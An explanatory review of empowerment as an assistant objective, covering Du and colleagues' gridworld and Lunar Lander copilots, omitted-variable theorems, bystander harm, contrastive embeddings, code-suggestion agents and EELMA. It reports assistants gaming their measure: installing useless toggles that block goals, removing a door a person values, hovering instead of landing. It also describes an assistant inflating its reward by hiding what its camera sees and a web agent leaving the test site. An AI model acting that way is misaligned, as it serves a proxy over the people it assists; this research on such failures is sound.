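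The same problem affects every measure that depends only on how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. If one person can walk to any of eight rooms and another can turn a disconnected dial to any of eight positions, their tables of actions, outcomes and probabilities are identical except for the labels. Any such measure therefore gives both people the same score. To rank the rooms above the dial, a designer has to add information about what the outcomes are.

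Variance does use such information, because it depends on distances. If positions are in metres, a person who can stand at either end of a 4-metre corridor has a variance of 4, which equals the total for 16 million grains of sand that can each be moved by a millimetre. This lowers the ranking of sand, although a desert has far more grains than that, but it also lowers the ranking of a box of pills that the person can move a few centimetres into reach. An informal forum post, *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, proposes favouring "qualitatively different" states instead, using distances in a space of meanings where a cat is closer to a dog than to a chair. Somebody still has to set those distances or train a system to set them.

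Control over something useless can still matter to a person. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) found that children and adults are sensitive to how controllable and how variable an effect is when they choose what to try. A disconnected dial might make a good toy for a child, so no fixed list of trivial things would suit everyone.

### The incentive to supply gadgets

Each two-way switch that an assistant adds to a person's controls doubles the number of outcomes, which adds one bit, whatever the switch is connected to. Opening a fifth room to someone who has four adds only $\log_2(5/4)$, or about 0.32 bits. A pointless switch therefore gains the assistant about three times as much as the extra room, so it will install the switch if both take the same effort. It would also count replacing 20 separate two-way settings with one sensible default as a loss of 20 bits.

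Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this can leave a person worse off than no gadget would. In their example, a robot chooses between two arrangements for the next three steps. In one, the person can flip one of seven toggles at each step, or none, but the robot blocks the way to all four goals the person might have. In the other, the toggles are frozen and the person can go to any goal. Their version of empowerment counts whole paths. The toggles allow $8^3 = 512$ paths, or 9 bits, while the open routes allow 13 (any of four goals at any of three steps, or none), or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the toggles, and the person can't reach any goal.

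The robot still prefers the toggles if it counts only end states, because the toggles give 64 patterns, or 6 bits, while the open routes give five places, or 2.3 bits. According to the preprint, an AI model carried out its derivations, but this example is small enough to check by hand. With more toggles or more steps, the gap between the path-based scores grows without limit.

The number of input sequences a person can produce limits their empowerment. With eight possible inputs at each of three steps, it can't exceed 9 bits in any surroundings. A device that displays every input it has received would bring the person to this limit, just as every cell of the maze scored the same once the outcome included every action taken. The assistant would then have no reason to unblock a door, and could raise empowerment further only by giving the person more possible inputs.

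The strength of this incentive depends on what the assistant can do. A robot that can only open doors can't hand out gadgets, but some software can add menus and settings with almost no effort. A designer could penalize the assistant for each new setting, but would have to choose the size of the penalty, as with the one for extra sensors.

Agents trained to seek empowerment do not always pursue trivia. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to seek states from which they could carry out many skills, and in Crafter, a survival game, the agents learned to do things such as build a house. But those agents were raising their own empowerment, and the game's designers had filled it with materials and tools that help a character survive. The settings in a flat full of programmable devices have not been selected in that way, so an assistant there could find many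 that add bits of empowerment without being useful to the resident.

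## Hand-picked variables and the options they leave out

Most designers avoid counting pixels by choosing a few variables, such as the person's location, and computing empowerment on those alone. Anything they leave out has no effect on the assistant's score. Du and colleagues built two early systems of this kind in 2020. They described the work as a proof of concept and, to their knowledge, the first successful use of the idea behind empowerment to assist real people.

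In the four-door example, the only variable on the list is the person's location. If the list also included where the person could put a parcel, it might be worth opening door A, which is too small for the person.

### Blocks on a grid

In the first of the two systems, a simulated person heads for a goal square on a grid. The person can't move the heavy blocks in the way, but the assistant can move a block to any free adjacent square. The assistant observes the person and the blocks but not the goal. To score a situation, the assistant samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. An end state is the final positions of the person and the blocks.

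Including the blocks probably adds nothing to this count. If only the person acts in the sampled trajectories, every block finishes where it started, so the number of end states equals the number of squares the person can reach. The blocks then matter only as obstacles. The paper's description leaves open whether the assistant also moves blocks during these trajectories. If it does, a loose block that could finish on any of eight squares would add as much as 3 bits, even though the person doesn't control it.

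Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals for each of two starting situations. In one, two blocks trapped the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks trapped the person in the centre. They compared empowerment with goal inference, and also tried replacing the count with variance. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

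| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance in place of empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
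| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference failed when an assistant with a long or wrong list of possible goals moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited on the square next to it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither made further progress.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues explain on their project page that an empowerment-maximizing assistant avoids blocking the person because doing so would reduce their empowerment. This protects access to the goal indirectly, since the assistant has no information about which square is the goal. Every block takes up one square, but when empowerment is computed over a limited number of steps, a block next to the person usually cuts off more squares than a distant one. The person waits beside the blocked goal, so the assistant has a reason to move that block.

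This works because the person's goal is a place and the assistant counts the places the person can reach. Suppose the person wanted an unobstructed view through a window. A block in front of the window would remove no more reachable squares than one in front of a bare stretch of wall, so the assistant would have no reason to keep the view clear. In the published reviews of the paper by Du and colleagues, one reviewer noted that in both test environments, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. The gridworld, which Myers and colleagues later reused for their own method, therefore shows that empowerment can help when the designer has picked the right variable, but it doesn't test what happens otherwise.

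### Landing a spacecraft

The second system assisted players of Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A trained "copilot" receives the player's input and chooses the action that the craft carries out. The copilot isn't given the location of the flags, but it has access to the player's last 20 inputs.

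The copilot's main reward depended on landing at the player's goal, so it was not fully goal-agnostic. One reviewer pointed out that the remembered inputs could help it infer where that goal was. Du and colleagues added an empowerment bonus to this reward. To estimate empowerment at each state, they simulated ten random trials and took the variance of the craft's final positions.

The copilot's description of the craft also includes velocity, tilt, speed of rotation and contact with the ground, but the bonus leaves these out. A trial that ends in a gentle touchdown therefore counts the same as one that ends in a crash at the same spot. The player cares about this difference, which depends largely on speed and tilt. In one sample flight without the bonus, the craft crashed because the copilot didn't slow it enough.

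Du and colleagues first tested the copilots with simulated players, each with a different fault. With a player that chose a wrong action 30% of the time, the bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. It also helped a player that did nothing and one that never used the main thruster. It made almost no difference to a player that often repeated its last action, which landed successfully 38.4% of the time without the bonus and 37.3% with it.

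They then recruited 20 people, who each played 50 games with each copilot without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first to separate its effect from that of practice. The players landed successfully in 17% of games without the bonus and 33% with it, a statistically significant difference. They also found the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier.

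The bonus improved landings without clearly increasing the players' sense of control. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggested that the copilot with the bonus kept the craft steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters. The study compared a bonus based on position with no bonus, so it can't show whether position was the best variable to count. Another reviewer had asked how the formulation of the state space affected the bonus.

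The weight on the bonus also mattered. In tests with simulated players, Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing the landing. They attributed this to the copilot prioritizing stability too much.

The choice of variable may have contributed to the hovering. A craft that has landed stays where it is, so its final position hardly varies and it earns almost no bonus. One reviewer similarly argued that when a craft is close to the goal, more of the random trials end there, which lowers the variance and gives the copilot a reason to prevent the landing. The experiments did not separate this effect from the preference for stability, so its role in the hovering is an inference.

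Adding ground contact to the list would solve only part of this problem. It would raise the score of situations in which the player can choose whether to land, because "landed" and "still flying" would count as different outcomes. But if the game ends on landing, a landed craft has only one possible future, so its empowerment is zero bits whichever variables are listed. The copilot still needs the main reward to reward landing.

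### What changes when variance replaces empowerment

The variance shortcut was fast enough for Du and colleagues to train the copilot while people played. To check that it was a reasonable substitute, they compared the two measures on a simulated pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum stood upright and low when it had too little energy to swing over the top. The shortcut also did well in the gridworld, although the person took longer to reach the goal and the assistant occasionally blocked them.

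Unlike mutual information, variance changes with the units. Suppose clearing a 2-metre corridor would let Ada, the wheelchair user from the earlier example, be at either end of it, and adjusting her backrest would let her set it either flat or raised by 40 degrees. Each job gives her two equally likely results in random trials, and so 1 bit of mutual information. The variance of her position is 1 square metre. The variance of the backrest angle is 400 if the designer measures it in degrees, but only about 0.12 in radians. An assistant that compared these variances as plain numbers would adjust the backrest if the angle were in degrees and clear the corridor if it were in radians.

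Using one unit throughout avoids this reversal, but the size of the bonus still depends on the unit. If every quantity is a length, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every variance by 10,000. The ranking of situations by variance stays the same, but the bonus becomes 10,000 times larger relative to the rest of the assistant's reward. To leave the assistant's behaviour unchanged, a weight of 0.001 on the bonus would have to fall to 0.0000001.

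Variance can also be higher when a person has fewer options. If a person can be only at the two ends of a 10-metre corridor, the variance of their position is 25 square metres. With eleven evenly spaced places along the corridor, the variance falls to 10, because most of those places are closer to the middle. Counting the outcomes gives the opposite ranking, with 1 bit for the two ends and about 3.5 bits for the eleven places.

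Even where the two measures rank options the same way, they can give different sizes for a gain. In the formula for a noisy continuous control, doubling the standard deviation of a person's results adds about 1 bit of empowerment when the noise is small, whatever the starting value. The variance, however, rises by 3 square metres when the standard deviation goes from 1 to 2 metres, and by 300 when it goes from 10 to 20. An assistant that maximises the variance bonus therefore has a much stronger reason to extend a range that is already wide.

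The procedure that Du and colleagues print has a further oddity. It joins the coordinates of all the final states into one long list and takes a single variance of that list. For sideways positions $x$ and heights $y$, the result is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{list}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \operatorname{Var}(y)}{2} + \left(\frac{\bar{x} - \bar{y}}{2}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. The last term has nothing to do with how much the trials differ. If all ten trials end at exactly the same point, with a sideways position of 0 and a height of 1, the list contains ten zeros and ten ones, so its variance is 0.25. On the ground at the same sideways position, it would be zero. If the program followed the printed procedure literally, height alone could earn the copilot a bonus, which would be another possible reason for hovering.

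Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute relies on noise being the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the person's actions. A reviewer had asked what a robotic wheelchair would do if it used this measure at a busy street. Someone who uses a pedestrian crossing almost always reaches the other side, whereas crossing through traffic can end in many ways. The dangerous route could therefore score higher, just as the television static scored higher than the lamp switch.

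### When the list omits something people care about

An *omitted variable* is a feature of the world that people care about but the representation leaves out. Omitting it may do harm. For example, suppose Ada can now reach four rooms and can open and close her bedroom door with a button on her chair, but a step keeps her off the balcony. Her assistant could take the bedroom door off its hinges and lay it over the step as a ramp.

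If the assistant counts only places, the ramp raises Ada's options from four to five, or from 2 bits to about 2.3 bits, so it removes the door. If it also counts whether the door is open or closed, her options fall from eight to five, or from 3 bits to about 2.3 bits, so it leaves the door alone. Ada may care a great deal about being able to shut her bedroom door, but an assistant that counts only places would remove that option without counting it as a loss.

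Some omissions concern how people feel rather than what they can do. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Tadiparthi, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2025) proposes human empowerment as a measure of how well a robot moves among people, because the usual measures emphasize comfort and social norms and often miss people's autonomy. A measure based only on where people can walk would miss their comfort instead, since a robot that passes close behind someone may leave every route open and still frighten them.

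A theorem about incomplete objectives suggests that such omissions could become more harmful the harder the assistant optimizes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with $L$ attributes, and a person who wants more of each. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so once they are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its objective until it gets as close to the maximum as the resource limit allows.

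The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could slightly reduce an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to increase a listed one. That would improve the robot's objective, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement.

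Suppose those two start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. As the robot shifts resources, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The robot continues because its objective is still increasing, and stops when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility has then fallen to about 14.1, below where it started. A designer who checked only the first part would conclude that the incomplete objective was working.

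By the second theorem, an incomplete objective can cause unlimited harm if, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. No attribute can then rise or fall forever while utility stays above a fixed level, so the robot will eventually push utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result covers every continuous objective that rises with each attribute it lists.

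The condition can fail, for example when the sum of two attributes can't exceed 10 and the person's utility is that sum. A robot told to increase only the first attribute can keep doing so forever by lowering the second. Utility can stay at 10 throughout because each unit gained in the first attribute makes up for a unit lost in the second.

### How far the theorem applies to empowerment

The theorem is about amounts of things people want, such as well-being, whereas empowerment measures the range of things they can bring about. An assistant that counts the temperatures Ada can set gets no reward for keeping her warm. The theorem applies only if the options themselves are treated as the attributes. For example, one attribute could be her bits of control over her location and another her bits of control over her doors.

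With that change, the first theorem applies only under three assumptions. Ada must benefit from every additional bit of control in each area, which the disconnected dials and switches in the previous section make doubtful. The assistant must be able to trade control in one area for control in another in small steps, but real options are often gained or lost all at once, as with the bedroom door. The assistant must also optimize to the limit, and a copilot with a small weight on its empowerment bonus may stop well before that.

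The basic argument still holds in many cases that don't meet all these conditions. Whenever the assistant can gain a counted option by removing an uncounted one, its objective favours the exchange. But many options in a flat support one another. Clearing Ada's hall lets her reach more rooms, along with the telephone in one and the window in another, even if neither is on the list. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such shared gains run out once the robot reaches the resource limit. The theorem doesn't establish whether an assistant in a home would reach that limit, which is an empirical question.

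The second theorem's unlimited harm does not carry over to empowerment, because the theorem requires omitted attributes that can fall far enough, and empowerment can't go below zero bits. The harm may still be severe, since losing perhaps a single bit can mean that someone can no longer call for help.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes to their model can improve the results. One lets the robot's objective refer to the full state, which supports penalizing side effects. The other lets the person revise the objective as the world changes. With the first change, Ada's assistant might leave the bedroom door in place because it is already there, even though nobody listed it as an option. But the assistant would then need a description that includes the door.

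### When the objective omits a person

An assistant can also harm people whose options it doesn't count. Unlike the harm from an omitted variable, this can happen even when the description of the world is complete, because the objective leaves out those people's empowerment. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using three simulated agents on a 5-by-5 grid: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach their own goals, and boxes can block their way. The assistant can move the boxes, and the researchers trained it to increase only the user's empowerment.

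Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment under each trained assistant with its empowerment under an assistant that acted at random. They used 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. Depending on its abilities, the empowerment-maximizing assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, while an assistant trained to infer and serve the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%. Both the 27% and the 96% came from assistants that could also freeze the bystander in place. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-maximizing assistant had little reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

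The harm took different forms. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that would have freed it. An assistant acting at random sometimes does better in such a case, so part of the measured loss comes from the trained assistant's failure to help.

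The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. An assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user did so less often. The researchers weighted both people equally and noted that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize.

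Adding people also requires the assistant to identify them and know what they can do, which Yang and colleagues consider potentially unrealistic when there are many bystanders. A contributor to an online forum discussion, *ave assistance via empowerment*, had a similar doubt about Du and colleagues' approach, even for a single user. The contributor was not optimistic that such methods would work for superhuman systems if they had to explicitly pick out a human from the environment.

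The test with both people in the objective also left out whether an agent had a key. In those layouts, an agent had to pick up a key before it could enter its goal and earn a reward. But the published procedure for estimating empowerment records only the agent's square after three steps, and measures how much information that square gives about the first of the three moves. Standing on a square with the key counts the same as standing there without it, so the assistant received no direct credit for helping either person get one. Some of the user's loss may come from this omission rather than from competition with the bystander, but the experiment can't separate the two because it did not test an objective that counted keys.

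## Learned embeddings and what they treat as the same

In the earlier example, Ada's assistant took her bedroom door off its hinges because nobody had put the door on the assistant's list of variables. A designer can avoid writing such a list by training a neural network to turn each observation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from which the assistant estimates empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* applied this approach to assistance in 2024. The training process determines which differences count as different outcomes, so nobody has to specify them.

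### Matching moments to futures

Myers and colleagues train three networks, each of which returned 100 numbers in their gridworld experiments:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ takes the current state, the robot's action and the human's action.
- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ takes the current state and the robot's action, but not the human's.
- $\psi(g)$ takes a future state $g$, a random number of steps ahead.

The training is a matching exercise. A computer picks $N$ moments from recordings of the person and the assistant acting together, and pairs each moment with a state that came later in the same recording. The networks then have to work out which of the $N$ futures followed which moment. They score each possible pair by multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results, which is called the inner product and written $\phi^\top\psi$. For moment $i$, training increases

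$$\log \frac{e^{\phi_i^\top \psi_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\phi_i^\top \psi_j}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right future. With four futures and equal scores, it is 25%. If the true pair scores 2 and the other three score 0, it rises to 71%. Training therefore pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes the others apart, which is why the method is called *contrastive learning*. Training also runs in the other direction, from futures to moments, and is repeated with $\phi'$ in place of $\phi$.

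After perfect training, $\phi^\top\psi(g)$ equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much likelier the future $g$ becomes once the state and both actions are known. The score with $\phi'$ does the same without the human's action. Subtracting one from the other gives the assistant's reward:

$$r = (\phi - \phi')^\top \psi(g) = \log \frac{P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(g \mid s, a^R)} + \text{constant}$$

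The reward is high when knowing what the person did makes the actual future much easier to predict. Apart from the constant, its average is the mutual information between the person's action and the future, which is the effective empowerment defined earlier. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the assistant to maximize this reward over time, while the embeddings continue to train on new recordings.

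Suppose Ada has one button for the kitchen light and one for the hall light, and presses each half the time. Each button turns its own light on and the other off. If she presses the kitchen button, a future with the kitchen lit has a probability of one. For someone who doesn't know which button she pressed, that future has a probability of one half. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the reward is 1 bit. If the wiring is broken and the lights switch at random, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The assistant therefore has a reason to repair the wiring, even though it doesn't know which room Ada wants to light.

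### A partition nobody wrote down

Now suppose $\psi$ gives the same 100 numbers to "kitchen lit" and "hall lit". Both futures then produce the same reward whatever Ada has just done, because the formula uses the future only through $\psi(g)$. Well-trained versions of $\phi$ and $\phi'$ can at best predict the merged outcome "one of the two is lit". With working wiring, that outcome is certain after either button, so the ratio is 1, the reward is zero, and the assistant gains nothing by repairing the wiring.

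The embedding thus serves as the function $f$ from the second section. States with the same $\psi$ form one group, and by the data-processing inequality, merging them can lower the true mutual information but never raise it. The embedding is harder to inspect than a hand-written $f$, because nobody can tell from a network's weights which states it merges. To find out whether $\psi$ distinguishes an open bedroom door from a closed one, a researcher has to run it on both states and compare the outputs.

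A distinction can be present in the embedding and still have almost no influence on the assistant. If the embeddings of two futures differ by a small vector $\delta$, their rewards differ by $(\phi - \phi')^\top \delta$. When $\delta$ has a length of 0.01 and $\phi - \phi'$ a length of 5, the rewards differ by at most 0.05. The difference in reward also depends on the direction of $\delta$. The embeddings of two futures may differ in whether the street lights are on, but if Ada's actions don't affect the street lights, $\phi - \phi'$ should have no component in that direction.

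### What perfect training would keep

With a large enough network, unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible score, the reward equals the true log ratio for the full future observation. It then counts everything in the observation that Ada's actions affect. If she idly runs her fingers through the sand tray from the earlier example and sets its 20 ridges at random, the sand contributes 20 bits. Perfect training would therefore make the reward count even a trivial option, as long as Ada uses it.

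*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that a state in a continuous world can have unlimited empowerment while being of arbitrarily little help with a task whose reward varies continuously. This is possible because tiny differences in position can carry a great deal of information even though they barely change how much the outcome is worth to the person.

Ji and colleagues dealt with trivial options by going back to a hand-picked list of variables, from which the network learned its embedding. They warn that an agent may otherwise gain empowerment by "perturbing controllable but meaningless variables". In one simulation, a four-legged robot can kick a ball, and the full state has 42 numbers, including the robot's joint angles. One version of empowerment counted all 42, and another counted only the ball's position. In Crafter, they counted only the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger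 and thirst because precise control over health would include being able to lower it. The agent could still use the full observation to choose its actions.

### What real training finds cheap to ignore

No real network reaches the perfect score. Which details a network leaves out depends on its size, the data and how much each detail helps with the matching exercise.

Suppose Ada uses her phone to call for help once in 10,000 steps, and each training batch contains 256 moments chosen at random. The probability that a batch includes a call is

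$$1 - 0.9999^{256} \approx 2.5\%$$

or about one batch in 40. In the other 39, a network that merges "Ada has called for help" with "Ada has not called" loses nothing. Averaged over all steps, telling the two apart can provide at most 0.0015 bits. A lamp that she turns on or off equally often can provide 1 bit, nearly 700 times as much.

Part of this neglect would remain even with a perfect embedding, because effective empowerment adds little for an option that someone rarely uses. According to *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), the empowerment of an agent's current behaviour can be a very weak bound on the maximum it could achieve. A perfect embedding would still give a reward of about 13 bits on the one occasion when Ada calls, while an embedding that merges the two outcomes gives none. With the merged embedding, the assistant could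 therefore unplug the phone without losing any reward.

The same process may drop trivial details. When training involves picking the correct future out of 256, it can gain at most $\log_2 256$, or 8 bits, over random guessing. If an embedding records only 12 of the 20 sand ridges, it can tell 4,096 patterns apart, and another future in the batch shares the correct one's pattern only about 6% of the time. The embedding comes within about 0.06 bits of the maximum, so recording the other eight ridges would barely improve the training score. A designer might be happy to lose the ridges but not the phone, and the score does not reflect that preference.

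Some details also make the exercise too easy. If the 256 moments come from 256 flats with different wallpaper, the wallpaper alone is enough to match each moment to its future. Both $\phi$ and $\phi'$ can then score close to the maximum without any information about what the residents did. So the difference between them, which is the assistant's reward, is close to zero.

Research on image recognition has found this kind of neglect in practice. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) describes *feature suppression*, in which a model uses only some of the features that would help it, often the simpler ones, such as colour rather than shape. The paper shows that minimising the kind of contrastive loss that Myers and colleagues use is not enough, in general, to prevent this. Changing the matching task can change which features the model learns, but when it learns one feature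 better, it often learns another less well.

A bigger embedding doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) argues that for images, an embedding with fewer than about 100 numbers must lose some information about the input. Training a longer embedding can stall at a padded version of a short one, which contains no more information. The score at that point is also close to the best possible, so recovering the lost features would barely improve it.

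Large systems trained on images and captions show similar gaps. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports that CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, gives unreasonably similar embeddings to some images with different meanings. These studies make it plausible that an embedding would lose information about Ada's phone, but none of them involved an assistant or anyone's options, so they don't show how often this would happen.

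### Results in gridworlds and a simulated kitchen

Myers and colleagues first tested their learned method on Du and colleagues' gridworld, with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, it reached a similar score to Du and colleagues' variance method but took longer. With more blocks, the learned method did much better, and the variance method did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then used Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks prepare dishes. The simulated human was a program trained to imitate recorded human play. The table gives the average scores from 2024 for three kitchen layouts. "Reward inference" is a form of goal inference.

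| Kitchen layout | Myers and colleagues | Random assistant | Reward inference | Variance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 36.7 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 69.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 |

The learned method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. In one sample from the Coordination Ring, the assistant followed the human's lead. It waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to that pot instead of filling a second pot that was nearly full.

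These results show that an assistant can work from a learned embedding in a setting where the variance method fails. They are weaker evidence that the embedding keeps the right distinctions, because the two methods also differ in what they measure and how far ahead they look. The tests also gave the assistant few trivial options to protect by mistake, since the objects in the kitchen were mostly ingredients and dishes needed for the task. Nobody has yet tested the method with real people, which Myers and colleagues list as a limitation.

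### Assistants that control what they observe

Myers and colleagues assume that the person and the assistant have the same view of the state. They warn that an assistant that can restrict the information in its own observations may be able to exploit the reward. They don't give an example, but the formula suggests how this could happen.

Suppose Ada always turns her lamp on in the morning and off in the evening. An assistant that can see the clock can predict each press of the switch, so the press adds no information about the lamp, and her effective empowerment over it is 0 bits. If the assistant turns its camera away from the clock, on and off presses look equally likely to it, and the lamp's later state shows which one she made. The estimate rises to 1 bit, although nothing has changed for Ada.

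Hiding details of the present can raise the true mutual information in this way, but hiding details of the future can't. Ordinary empowerment doesn't have this weakness, because extra information about the starting situation never lowers its average. An assistant that controls its camera could also point it at whatever Ada influences most. If it watched the television with 100 channels rather than the door it had blocked, its estimate would leave out the lost exit.

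### Program text as the state

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code. These assistants are large language models, which generate text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text of the program so far, with no learned embedding. The assistant suggests a continuation, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then types something.

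The effective empowerment of the programmer's next token is

$$I(\text{token}; \text{later text} \mid \text{text so far}) = H(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) - H(\text{token} \mid \text{later text}, \text{text so far})$$

Ellis and colleagues drop the last term and use the first as an upper bound. In their formal model, the program only grows, so the later text still contains the token, which makes the last term zero and the bound exact. Empowerment then becomes the unpredictability of the programmer's typing. Under this measure, two programs that differ only in a variable name are as distinct as two that compute different things.

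What the method does ignore depends on a language model that estimates how likely each continuation is. The researchers take existing programs, cut each one at a random point, and find the longest stretch of the following text that satisfies

$$-\log_2 P(\text{stretch} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

The assistant learns to write a stretch of predictable text and then stop. The idea is that predictable text gives the programmer little empowerment, so the assistant should write it and leave the less predictable choices to the programmer. The parameter $\eta$ sets the minimum probability that the model must assign to the whole stretch. In the simulations, $\eta$ was 0.32, which put the minimum at about 80%. That allows four tokens if each has a probability of 95%. In the study with real programmers, $\eta$ was 4, which lowered the minimum to about 6%. The stretch could then run to 54 such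 tokens, or include three choices with even odds.

Predictability is a poor measure of how much a choice matters. A programmer may not care whether a variable is called `total` or `result`, but if the model assigns both names equal probability, the choice counts as 1 bit. Whether a comparison uses `<` or `<=` can determine whether the program works, yet the assistant will fill in the operator if the model assigns it a high enough probability. The model was given the program text but not the problem the program was meant to solve, so it couldn't use the goal to distinguish important choices from unimportant ones.

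The assistant still performed well. In simulations where one language model acted as the programmer and another as the assistant, the method's success rate was more than twice that of the strongest alternative. Eighteen people then compared the trained assistant with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained one more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. They also rated its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but this was not statistically significant.

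The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. People may have preferred it just because it suggested less, whether or not it stopped at the decisions they cared about. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, and Ellis and colleagues note that ordinary code may need a more robust way to estimate likelihood. Whoever chooses that estimator also influences which decisions the assistant leaves to the programmer.

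### Paraphrases, error messages and passwords

A different approach to text merges sentences that mean the same thing. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use it in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* to measure how much influence an AI agent has over its surroundings, rather than to train an assistant for a person. Their method, EELMA, passes each observation through an existing text encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, and reduces the result to 32 numbers. It then trains contrastive networks like those of Myers and colleagues, in batches of 256 examples.

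If a program counts every distinct sentence as a separate state, "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as two outcomes. To test whether EELMA avoids this, Song and colleagues had a language model reword the descriptions in two simple games. In a gridworld, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, while counting sentences gave an error of 0.30 bits.

The results for the other game, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, are hard to reconcile. In the main table, EELMA's typical error on reworded text is 0.13 bits, slightly lower than on the original format. But an appendix reports that its average estimate on reworded text was only 0.025 bits, when the true average was 0.295. If both figures weight the states equally, the typical error can't be smaller than the gap between the averages, which is 0.27 bits. According to the appendix, the method works less well on this puzzle, where the descriptions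 must specify which disks are on which rod.

In more realistic tests, the embedding kept distinctions that had little to do with useful control. In a simulated customer-service task for a shop, smaller, weaker models invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages. EELMA counted these as influence, so these models scored higher. In a web-browsing test, one model left the test site in about 40% of its attempts at tasks on a copy of the forum Reddit, often for the real Reddit. This raised its score even though it was failing the tasks.

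EELMA also identified some very important actions. In one test, an agent had to find a password and log in to a shop's administration page. Entering a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average, and entering an invalid one scored −0.11. True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can because it is approximate. Nobody had specified that logging in was important. But the agent logged in successfully in 137 of 182 attempts, so successful logins were common in the data, unlike Ada's call for help.

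Much of the filtering happens before the embedding. The web-browsing agent received each page as an *accessibility tree*, a simplified text description of up to 4,096 tokens that emphasizes the elements a user can operate. The encoder may never receive differences in layout or in the content of a picture, and it receives nothing beyond the token limit.

### Changing only the embedding

A researcher could find out how much an embedding affects the help people get by training the same assistant with different embeddings and comparing what it does. No such experiment appears to have been published. Myers and colleagues tested what happened when the networks no longer received the robot's action, and when the assistant maximized only its immediate reward, but they didn't compare different versions of $\psi$. They reduced the embedding from 100 numbers to 3, but only to visualize it.

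Song and colleagues ran an experiment that changed only the text encoder. On the reworded gridworld, the typical error was 0.054 bits with one encoder, 0.045 with a larger version of it, and 0.034 with a third, the smallest of the three. The true average in this game was about 0.13 bits, so the errors ranged from a quarter to two fifths of that value. In a separate test, using an encoder without adapting it to the game roughly doubled its error. The choice of encoder therefore changes the estimate, though no assistant acted on these estimates.

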